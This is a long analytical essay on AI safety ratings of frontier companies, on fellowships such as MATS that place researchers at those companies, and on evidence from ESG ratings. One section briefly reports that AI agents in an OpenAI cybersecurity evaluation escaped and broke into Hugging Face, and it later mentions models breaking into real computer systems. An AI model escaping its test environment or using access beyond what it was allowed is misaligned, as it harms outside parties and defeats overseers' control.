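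Seven academics and governance specialists read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. They had no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base the grade for current harms mostly on a lawsuit over a user's death, while another relied mainly on benchmarks. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ means every reviewer gave a C+ or half gave a B+ and half a D+.

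The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this method's weaknesses. Reviewers have to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and they often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just hasn't disclosed what it does. They also can't judge how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The index will therefore give little help to a reader choosing between security jobs, even though protecting models was the work that critics of 80,000 Hours' job board found hardest to object to.

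Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. That could make the grades harsher, but probably for every company, which would leave the order much the same. Mistral's objection concerns the order. It releases its models for anyone to download and modify, and says that the businesses using them can add the safety controls they need. The four lowest places did include two other developers of open models, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. But Mistral had also done badly on the safety benchmarks and published no safety framework, and releasing a model openly doesn't prevent a company from publishing one.

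### What happens when the weights change

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind, and an F for the other six.

Even those three passing grades may overstate the quality of the companies' plans. The reviewers found that none of the three leaders had an explicit strategy for controlling much more capable systems. According to the institute, they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. This resembles the halo effect, although the reviewers had good reason to count research, which they were required to grade. A reader who takes the D+ as a grade for a company's plan will still overestimate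 the plan.

In the overall grade, good marks for openness can make up for bad marks on existential safety. The table below shows how much this matters. It converts the letters into points on the institute's scale (B = 3.0, B- = 2.7, C+ = 2.3). The first average weights all six domains equally. The second gives existential safety half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other five.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
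|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) |
| **Equal weights** | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| **Existential safety at half** | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 |

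Anthropic's other five domains average 2.80, so its second score is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 2.80 = 2.05. All three companies drop by 0.3 to 0.5 points and stay in the same order. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.45 to 0.27, and it disappears for someone who cares only about existential safety, since both companies have a D+ in that domain. According to the institute's summary, one reviewer similarly remarked that the differences are marginal for the largest risks, and that companies promoting their product as safer than its rivals invite the charge of safety-washing.

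These averages are only illustrative because they are based on rounded letter grades. The institute appears to round down, which would explain why the published scores are higher than the equal-weight averages. Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B-. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025, a C+, to 2.28 in July 2026, a C, although the July report still lists it as a C+ in one place. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a grade by 0.3 points, the overall score falls by 0.01. Three such changes would account for OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C.

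Ren and colleagues' finding that some safety benchmarks mostly track general capability is a limited concern here. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of benchmarks, and they would make up about 7% of the overall grade if every indicator in that domain counted equally.

### First place with a C+

A rank compares companies with each other rather than with a standard, as a grade does, so some company will come first however badly they all do. In risk assessment, for example, the Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI's grade from a B in December 2025 to a C+ in July 2026, but also announced in July that OpenAI now led the domain. A journalist could have written an accurate headline about either the lower grade or the higher rank.

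Most headlines about the July index focused on failure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with the low grades, while Axios and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) led with weakened promises and named no winner. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* began with the winner and mentioned only in the second half of its headline that no company had earned more than a C+. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, had a critical headline but opened its first sentence with Anthropic's top score. The story also swapped two Chinese companies at one point, putting DeepSeek, which had received an F, fifth and Z.ai eighth.

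Coverage of earlier editions was similarly mixed. The Future of Life Institute's list of coverage of the first index, in December 2024, includes a TIME article called "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" and an IEEE Spectrum article about "lousy grades". A year later, Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) blamed the whole industry, while Fortune (2025) ran what appears to be the same article under a headline that singled out the worst performers.

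So the press doesn't generally use the index to promote the top-ranked company, but writers still tend to use the word "safest". In 2024 TIME reported Anthropic's C as a sign of room for improvement "among even the industry's safest players". Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. Krishan meant this ironically, since the article was about reports that the American military had used Anthropic's technology in a campaign that included a deadly strike on a girls' school in Iran. The experts had given Anthropic the highest of nine low grades, so a reader who remembers only the opening will think they judged the company much more favourably than they did.

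The rank and the grade are useful for different decisions. A business buying an AI model from one of the nine companies can reasonably look at the rank, because it needs to know which supplier is better. A legislator deciding whether companies can regulate themselves needs the grade, since the rank doesn't help with that decision. The index may therefore affect the companies' sales quite differently from their public standing. First place might give buyers a reason to switch to that company, but low grades for every company would not.

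Another safety organisation has since said that Anthropic, the top-ranked company in the July index, is not safe. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement that contrasted the company's safety branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report more than 1,000 signatories. The statement is compatible with the index, because Anthropic can be the most careful of nine companies and still not be careful enough. One of the index's reviewers called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

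### How quickly a grade goes out of date

OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in the index published in July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

The reviewers may still have read their evidence correctly. OpenAI led because it tested for a broad range of risks and worked with a variety of outside testers. None of the domain's six indicators covers how securely a company runs its tests, and a company that runs more tests of dangerous abilities has more opportunities for an accident. But many people would expect the leader in "risk assessment" to keep a risky experiment under control. The grade was no evidence of that, so any such confidence they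 drew from it gave OpenAI unearned credit.

The written comments would have been more useful than the letter grade. The reviewers had noticed that OpenAI finished its external testing only after its own staff had been using a model widely for some time, and the institute recommended that OpenAI examine the risks of internal use before it begins. The recommendation draws attention to what can go wrong inside a company before a model's release, though it wasn't a prediction of the break-in.

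Anthropic's grades also went out of date quickly. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4, the fifth version that year, on 8 July. The index had come out the day before, so the reviewers must have graded an earlier version. Two months later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. External testing before release is one of the index's indicators, so the reviewers would presumably have wanted to consider this.

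The Future of Life Institute says on its website that its index uses evidence only up to 3 June. Since it updates the index only twice a year, evidence that was a month old on publication may be seven months old before a new grade replaces the current one.

### Other raters and other standards

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, published its first ratings in October 2024. It assessed how six companies searched their models for flaws, anticipated threats and reduced risks. According to TIME, Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI scored zero. In the next round Anthropic came first again, but its score fell to 35% and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

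*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's most detailed assessment, which scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider", and each score came with quotations and reasons. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

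Stelling and colleagues put Meta, with 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, with 20%, whereas the AI Safety Index has Google DeepMind well ahead. They attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, while other raters also count research and documentation. Because the scores depend on judgement, it would be unwise to choose between the two companies based on a one-point lead.

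The raters also differ in how harshly they grade. The index gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it about a third of the available marks. Anthropic had rewritten the framework between the two assessments, but the reviewers thought the rewrite had weakened its promises. The gap probably exists mainly because SaferAI was measuring a young industry against nuclear power. An absolute grade therefore needs as much explanation as a rank. Readers who don't know the standard have to guess it, as the participants in Pfeuffer's experiment did with the traffic-light labels.

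When several raters all put Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had started from scratch, because one of them drew on the work of two others. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence for them, although the institute's reviewers did the grading themselves. The institute also used a record of published safety research from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in SaferAI's assessment. It disclosed this, but readers who see only the table of scores won't know.

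Some raters use the language of safety or openness for much narrower measurements. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, assesses Anthropic's disclosures one by one. A company can earn a point by naming the program that collects its training data from the web and explaining how website owners can opt out. Anthropic got no point for disclosing how it trains on data from people's use of its products. These scores measure how much a company discloses, so a company that acted recklessly could still score well if it fully disclosed its conduct.

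Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest rating, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try to trick them. This is useful to someone choosing a model for customer service, but it doesn't measure whether the developer would delay a dangerous release. The name invites confusion because a company that did well could truthfully advertise its place on a "safety index".

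### Did companies improve after the grades?

The case for publishing grades depends on whether companies respond to them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He also pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. But answering the survey shows only that a company cares about its grade. Participation also did not grow between December 2025, when five of eight companies answered, and July 2026, when five of nine did and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition.

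The scores themselves have changed less than the coverage might suggest. The Future of Life Institute gave the three leaders these scores in its last three editions:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores rose in the second half of 2025 and then fell slightly, while Anthropic's has hardly changed. Anthropic may have less reason to improve, as Vaintrob fears happens to companies with good reputations, since a company that is already first gains little publicity from a higher score. Alternatively, its improvements in other areas may have offset the reviewers' disapproval of its weakened promise to pause development. Changes to the indicators and the panel could also hide a small trend or create the appearance of one.

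Meta looks like the best example of a company that responded to the rankings. It got an F in the first index and a D+ in July 2026, when it rose from sixth place to fourth. It rose similarly in SaferAI's ratings. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta overtook it in the next round. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, told Semafor that companies had at first not even written down their plans, and that many had since taken the "big step" of doing so.

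Other pressures could explain these changes just as well. Companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to such documents. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. Its reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, which probably had little to do with the scorecard.

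Grades based on documents can also reward companies for making stronger promises without acting on them. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. A rater who reads only the framework would still give xAI credit for the promise. The AI Safety Index is less prone to this mistake because its reviewers also consider incidents and what companies actually test, and in July they gave xAI an F.

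A fairer test would compare practices that raters grade with similar practices they don't. If a company published a whistleblowing policy soon after the institute began to grade such policies, but was no more open about its other employment policies, the grade would be a plausible cause. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for AI companies, although more research exists on how firms respond to ESG ratings.

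## Fellowships and training programmes that send people to AI companies

Training programmes recruit mentors from AI companies and send trainees to work at them. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS, around 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, so roughly one in 18 received an offer.

### How a programme lends credit to a company

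MATS selects its mentors as well as its fellows. It accepted 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, so selection is a mark of approval for the mentor's research and ability to supervise. A 2024 MATS survey of alumni found that the most helpful mentors had experience and time to spare, and that they included several safety researchers at frontier companies. A good supervisor can work for a careless company, but a newcomer who spends a few months learning from that supervisor may come to think better of the company too. This halo effect could be stronger than any produced by a job listing, because the newcomer has got to know someone at the company.

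Programmes also advertise where their alumni went. LASR Labs, which trains researchers in London, tells prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a fellowship in AI policy, gives a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations. The programmes presumably count a safety job at a frontier company as a success, just as they count a job at a non-profit. An applicant will reasonably conclude that the programme thinks such jobs are worth having, and may also conclude that it thinks well of the companies.

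Well-known recruits can lend a company credibility without attending any programme. Joe Carlsmith had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, when he announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He explained the move in a post that he showed to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself. That disclaimer has the same weakness as the ones on job boards, since people who respect Carlsmith's judgement will still notice where he chose to work.

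The company also gains recruits whom outsiders expect to care about safety, though it is unclear how far programmes select for this. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS used the following score to decide which applicants for experimental research would reach the final stage:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS reduced the research-skills part of the score for applicants whose experience was less relevant to the projects they had applied for. The formula did not directly measure concern about AI, so two equally skilled applicants would have received similar scores even if one feared human extinction and the other wanted a well-paid job. But applicants described their motivation at an earlier stage and mentors made the final choice, so concern may have counted at those points.

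Critics on AI safety forums complain that many recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Ryan Kidd of MATS disputes that this is true of half of them, but he agrees that a growing number of mentors mainly want people who can carry out experiments, and he considers this a good thing. Having been a MATS fellow is therefore strong evidence that someone can do machine-learning research, but weaker evidence that they would object to a reckless release, as the public might hope a safety-minded employee would.

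MATS and Astra, a fellowship run by the research centre Constellation, are independent of the companies. Either could turn away a company's researchers if it lost confidence in the company. Frontier companies also run their own programmes, such as Anthropic Fellows and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI announced in April 2026. These may produce useful research, and they let the company try out possible recruits. But by Spence's standard they are weak evidence about the company's conduct, because a careless company could fund one just as easily. They become curated endorsements only when someone outside the company recommends them. A newcomer who finds Anthropic Fellows next to MATS on a list of AI safety fellowships could easily miss that only MATS is independent.

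### Where the alumni go

The broadest evidence comes from a researcher who reviewed the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. The researcher made a rough estimate that 4.5% of the 647, or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The researcher extracted the information with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working on safety, and warned that the results were only indicative.

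The 4.5% figure excludes people on safety teams, so the total share at frontier companies must be higher. It also combines very different jobs, and could include both someone who protects a company's models from theft and someone who makes them more powerful. A breakdown by company and role would be much more informative, but none of the programmes seems to have published one.

MATS's 2024 survey covered fewer people in more detail. It went to alumni of the first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working on alignment or on methods of controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

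That last figure could be too low, because about 85 alumni didn't answer. If they were ten times as likely as the respondents to work on capabilities, about 13 of the 157 alumni did so, or 8%. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, though nobody knows how much this affects the figure. MATS also described the jobs of two more alumni who worked on capabilities but answered too late to be included in its statistics.

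Of the three people in this category, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities. One of them also worked on alignment. The third was helping start-ups that aimed to make AI safer, so the label fits that person only loosely. The two at Anthropic are the clearest examples of what critics fear, because a safety programme trained them and they then helped a frontier company build more powerful models.

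MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It gives no response rate, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. MATS also breaks the results down by cohort. In the most recent one, 94% of the 18 respondents fall under "AI safety org" and 100% under "frontier lab". Because the categories overlap almost completely, they can't show what share of alumni work at frontier companies.

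The 2025 survey is more useful on how MATS helps people find work. Thirty-two respondents credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. A fellowship provides this signal, and when the mentor works at a frontier company, the fellow leaves with a reference that is probably most valuable at that company.

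### What the programmes have not measured

These figures show where some alumni ended up, but not whether the programme made a difference. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited how 17 talent programmes, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic Fellows, measured their results.

| What the programme had done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison with similar people who did not take part | 0 |
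| Chosen its measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Published caveats beside its main figure | 2 |
| Published the full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |

Programmes that considered what would have happened without them asked their participants. Some alumni gave MATS a lot of credit, and one said that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wouldn't exist without it. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines a weak answer with a stronger one, and people who enjoyed a programme may overrate what it did for them. The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

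A programme adds a careful person to a frontier company only if the fellow would not have got a job there anyway and the company would not otherwise have hired someone equally careful. Surveys of alumni can provide some evidence about the first condition, but the second depends on who else was on the shortlist, which only the employer knows.

The auditor proposed comparing the last applicants a programme admitted with the first it turned down. Programmes give applicants numerical scores, and people just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able. If the admitted group does better later, the programme is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

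Suppose 80% of a programme's alumni are working on AI safety 18 months after they applied. The figure is 60% among applicants who only just got in and 45% among those who only just missed out. For people near the cutoff, the programme has raised the chance of a safety career by about 15 percentage points, which is far less impressive than 80%. But with 30 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 25 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 300 in each group, the margin would be about 8 points. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

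The study would cost little because programmes already have the scores, and researchers could look up most careers on public profiles. The auditor's main measure, full-time work on AI safety, leaves out employers and roles. If the study recorded these too, it would show whether a fellowship makes people more likely to join a frontier company, and whether they work on its safety team or help to build its models.

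One objection to comparing applicants near the cutoff is that a few exceptional fellows, who score far above it, may account for most of a programme's impact. The auditor answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are sound. A programme's staff could use the comparison to decide whether to admit ten more people, but not whether the programme should exist.

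Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't expect every placement to depend on it. In the 2024 survey, 24% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by at least a month. Kidd also said Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, had investigated its impact in detail but had not published the results. He would welcome an evaluation by a capable independent team, but thought it would need people who understand AI safety strategy, and that such people are hard to hire.

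Most of Kidd's other objections were to a commenter's separate idea of admitting one cohort partly by lottery. MATS's mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, so they might leave if MATS assigned them people at random. Results would also take 6 to 18 months, which he considered a long time when transformative AI might be only a few years away. These are reasonable arguments against a lottery, but they hardly apply to the auditor's proposal, which uses decisions that programmes have already made. Programmes may respond more to embarrassment than to argument. After reading the audit, ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

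### What a good reputation is worth to an employer

Companies benefit when good people want to work for them, and experiments outside AI suggest that a reputation for responsibility helps a great deal with this. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a company and advertised data-entry jobs. They varied the wage and told only some job-seekers about the company's socially useful work. Mentioning that work raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work.

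In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) offered short-term jobs on two online marketplaces and asked workers how much they wanted to be paid. Those who had read about the employer's social responsibility asked for less, and the best performers lowered their requests the most. If the same is true in AI, a company with a reputation for safety can hire good researchers for less than its rivals, or better researchers for the same money.

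In both experiments, the employer supplied the flattering information and applicants had little means of checking it, so a careless employer could have sent the same message. This is worrying for AI because the companies that have done least to earn a reputation for safety may benefit most from having one. A safety programme that welcomes a company's staff as mentors makes such a message from that company more believable.

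*Third Party Employment Branding* (Dineen and Allen, 2016) studied something closer to an outside endorsement, certification in "best places to work" competitions. It found that certified companies had lower staff turnover and, under some conditions, a better pool of applicants. Certification was not random, so part of the difference may come from whatever already made these companies good employers.

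None of these results gives a figure for AI researchers, who differ from data-entry workers in pay, bargaining power and knowledge of their employers. Among MATS alumni, 30% said they would have worked without a stipend, which suggests that a sense of purpose can partly replace money in this field too. But they were talking about a short fellowship and might answer differently about a career at a company.

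### A resignation at Anthropic

Recruits who care about safety can also embarrass their employer. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a statement on X, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

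Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, contrasted Coxon's resignation with Anthropic's long-standing claim to be the most safety-minded of the leading companies. Neither Coxon's statement nor his interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains why he joined, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's reputation attracted him and then disappointed him. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. The headline on Huamani's article referred to three years "at the lab", but Coxon had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

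Coxon's view of Anthropic was also kinder than his statement suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that it would have to. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) cites a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This is consistent with the AI Safety Index, which ranked Anthropic first with a C+. On Coxon's account, people who joined Anthropic because it seemed safer than OpenAI would have been right about that, but wrong if they had concluded that it was safe.

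Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had also left Anthropic earlier in the year, with a letter warning that the "world is in peril", as Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reported. Sharma's fears went well beyond AI, and he wrote that he was proud of his work there, so his departure is weaker evidence about the company than Coxon's.

Coxon's case was unusual because senior colleagues agreed with him in public and stayed at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. His team had earlier recruited a MATS alumnus. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there,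 wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

### Careful people inside a company that keeps going

Supporters of talent programmes could take this as a success. People who understand the danger hold senior posts at Anthropic and feel free to speak about it. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but credits it with having "hired and worked to establish" a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is still inadequate. Employees have also put collective pressure on their companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had broken into real computer systems, and attributes these steps partly to the growing concern.

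Sceptics can point out that the pauses did not stop the race. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If Coxon is right about his colleagues, concern among staff can even speed a company up, because people who think a rival would be more reckless have a reason to build the technology first. A programme that sends such people to Anthropic may then give it more capable and committed staff without making it more cautious.

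How much influence a recruit has also depends on the job. MATS Research distinguishes researchers at frontier companies, who test new safety methods, from the engineers who build those methods into products. The engineers have to make a model safer without making it worse at following instructions or writing code, so they deal directly with conflicts between safety and commercial aims. Companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. Fellows from outside have a better chance of getting a research job, where they may find a serious problem but have to persuade someone else to act on it.

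Published evidence doesn't show how often alumni of these programmes change company decisions, because the programmes count jobs and papers instead. The case for placing people at an AI company is strongest for safety research that the company uses and for jobs with some say over what it releases. It is weakest for pretraining jobs, where even employees worried about safety spend their time making models more capable. But programmes can list both kinds of job as placements at the same company, and an outsider who hears only that safety-trained people work there will give the company the same credit for either.

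Outsiders can learn more from a company's decision to employ such people if they are free to leave and talk. Hiring them without silencing them meets Spence's test, because a careless company has more to fear from what they might say. OpenAI's old gagging agreements removed much of that risk, and therefore much of the signal. When Coxon left Anthropic, he had no shares to protect and an audience of more than 100 million, yet he said that he had not seen it cut corners. His statement is better evidence of how Anthropic behaved during his four months there than its employment of MATS alumni, however many it has, though he doubted that it would hold out against pressure from competitors.

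## What ESG ratings and indices do for a company's reputation

AI companies have received safety grades only since 2024, so hardly anyone has had time to study how the grades affect them. But analysts have rated companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct for more than 30 years, and economists have followed thousands of those companies to see how investors and officials treated them and whether their conduct improved.

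### From company data to a letter grade

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) describes how MSCI, a leading rater, grades companies. Its analysts use company disclosures, news reports and internal models to score 37 issues, such as carbon emissions and corruption. The score for each issue combines the company's exposure to the risk with how well the company manages that risk. The analysts give more weight to issues they think matter more financially, compare the company's total with the totals of others in its industry, and convert the result into one of seven grades from CCC to AAA.

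An AAA ESG rating means that a company handles risks to its own business better than its competitors do, so even an oil company can earn one. Someone who doesn't know the method could easily misread the rating.

An ESG index is a list of companies with good scores, often the best in each industry. Some funds buy shares in every company on such a list. The world's 2,500 largest companies can apply each year to join the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index, which began in 1999, by filling in a questionnaire. Roughly a tenth get in. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *The Benchmark That Changed the World* (2019) calls inclusion a "badge of honor" among sustainability champions. Fund managers use ratings and indices because many have promised to consider ESG, and some are required by their funds' rules to hold well-rated companies.

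### How investors respond

On 1 March 2016 the financial research firm Morningstar began to display sustainability ratings for more than 20,000 mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares in many companies. Together the funds held over $8 trillion. Morningstar ranked each fund against similar ones by the ESG scores of the companies whose shares it held. The top 10% got five globes, labelled "High", and the bottom 10% got one, labelled "Low". The scores and the funds' holdings were already public, so the launch changed only how the funds were presented and shows what a label can do by itself.

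Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, compared the money flowing in and out of these funds in the nine months before the launch and the 11 months after it. Before the launch, the future one-globe and five-globe funds attracted money at similar rates. Afterwards, compared with what they could have expected without the label, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size, or $24 billion to $32 billion, and one-globe funds lost about 6%, or $12 billion to $15 billion. Investors were withdrawing about 0.4% a month from the average fund at the time, so most of the five-globe funds' gain was money that investors would otherwise have withdrawn.

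Funds with two, three or four globes fared no differently from one another. Morningstar also printed each fund's exact percentile beside the globes, in smaller type, but investors seem to have ignored it. Funds just inside the top tenth did better than near-identical funds just outside it, and funds just inside the bottom tenth did worse than those just above it.

Many investors probably misread the label too. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people online what "sustainability" covers, 79% mentioned the environment and fewer than half mentioned any other single topic, although the ratings also covered social conduct and governance. In a separate experiment, business students and online participants expected five-globe funds to earn more at lower risk. The real five-globe funds earned no more than others over the 11 months, a short period for judging returns. This looks like a halo effect,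 in which people who approved of a fund's ethics thought better of its finances. It does not explain all the extra money, because participants who cared about social or environmental factors favoured five-globe funds more than their financial expectations justified.

Share prices have responded much less to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. In *Do investors actually value sustainability?*, Hawn, Chatterji and Mitchell (2018) used an event study to measure how far share prices departed from their expected paths around announcements that companies had joined, left or stayed on the index. They studied companies from 27 countries between 1999 and 2015, and compared them with companies outside the index that were in the same industry and had similar profits and assets. Investors cared little about any of the three events, though they seemed to value staying on the index more over time.

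Companies of similar size may behave differently, so Durand, Paugam and Stolowy (2019), in *Do investors actually value sustainability indices?*, repeated the study with a comparison group of companies that another rater considered about as responsible as those in the index. This comes close to a test for unearned credit, since the two groups had similar records but only one was in the index. Again, the events had no significant effect on share prices or trading volumes. But more financial analysts followed companies that joined, and long-term investors such as pension funds increased their stakes in companies that stayed. In an interview, Paugam and Stolowy put the gains at up to five more analysts over a decade and an average of $150 million in shares moving to long-term investors. The shareholdings are better evidence of trust, since an extra analyst may be a critic.

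Morningstar's globes moved so much money, while the Dow Jones index barely moved prices, partly because funds and shares work differently. When savers want more of a mutual fund, its manager issues new units and the fund grows. A company has a fixed number of shares in the short run, so every buyer needs a seller. Investors who don't care about sustainability will sell to those who do for slightly more than the usual price, and with enough such sellers the price hardly changes. Morningstar also put its globes on the page where savers compared funds, whereas the Dow Jones index covers very large companies that traders already know well.

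A study's length also affects what it finds. Durand and colleagues looked at prices over three days, but *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found that funds with an ESG mandate took up to two years to react to a new MSCI rating. It followed 3,665 listed American companies through 4,679 rating changes between 2013 and 2020. Two years after a rating change, these funds owned 13.1% less of a downgraded company than before and 17.1% more of an upgraded one. Shares in downgraded companies returned 2.37% less than expected over the first year, while upgrades had a weaker positive effect.

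These funds sold too little stock to explain the fall in price by themselves. On average they held about 0.06% of a company's shares, so cutting their stake in a $10 billion company by 13.1% would mean selling about $800,000 of stock. A 2.37% fall in the share price would reduce that company's value by $237 million. Either many other investors also follow the rating, or downgrades tend to coincide with other bad news.

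Fabisik, Ryf and colleagues (2023) avoided this second possibility by studying companies whose ratings fell only because the rater had changed its method. Lenders charged these companies more than they charged companies that kept their ratings, and changes in the risk of default did not explain the difference.

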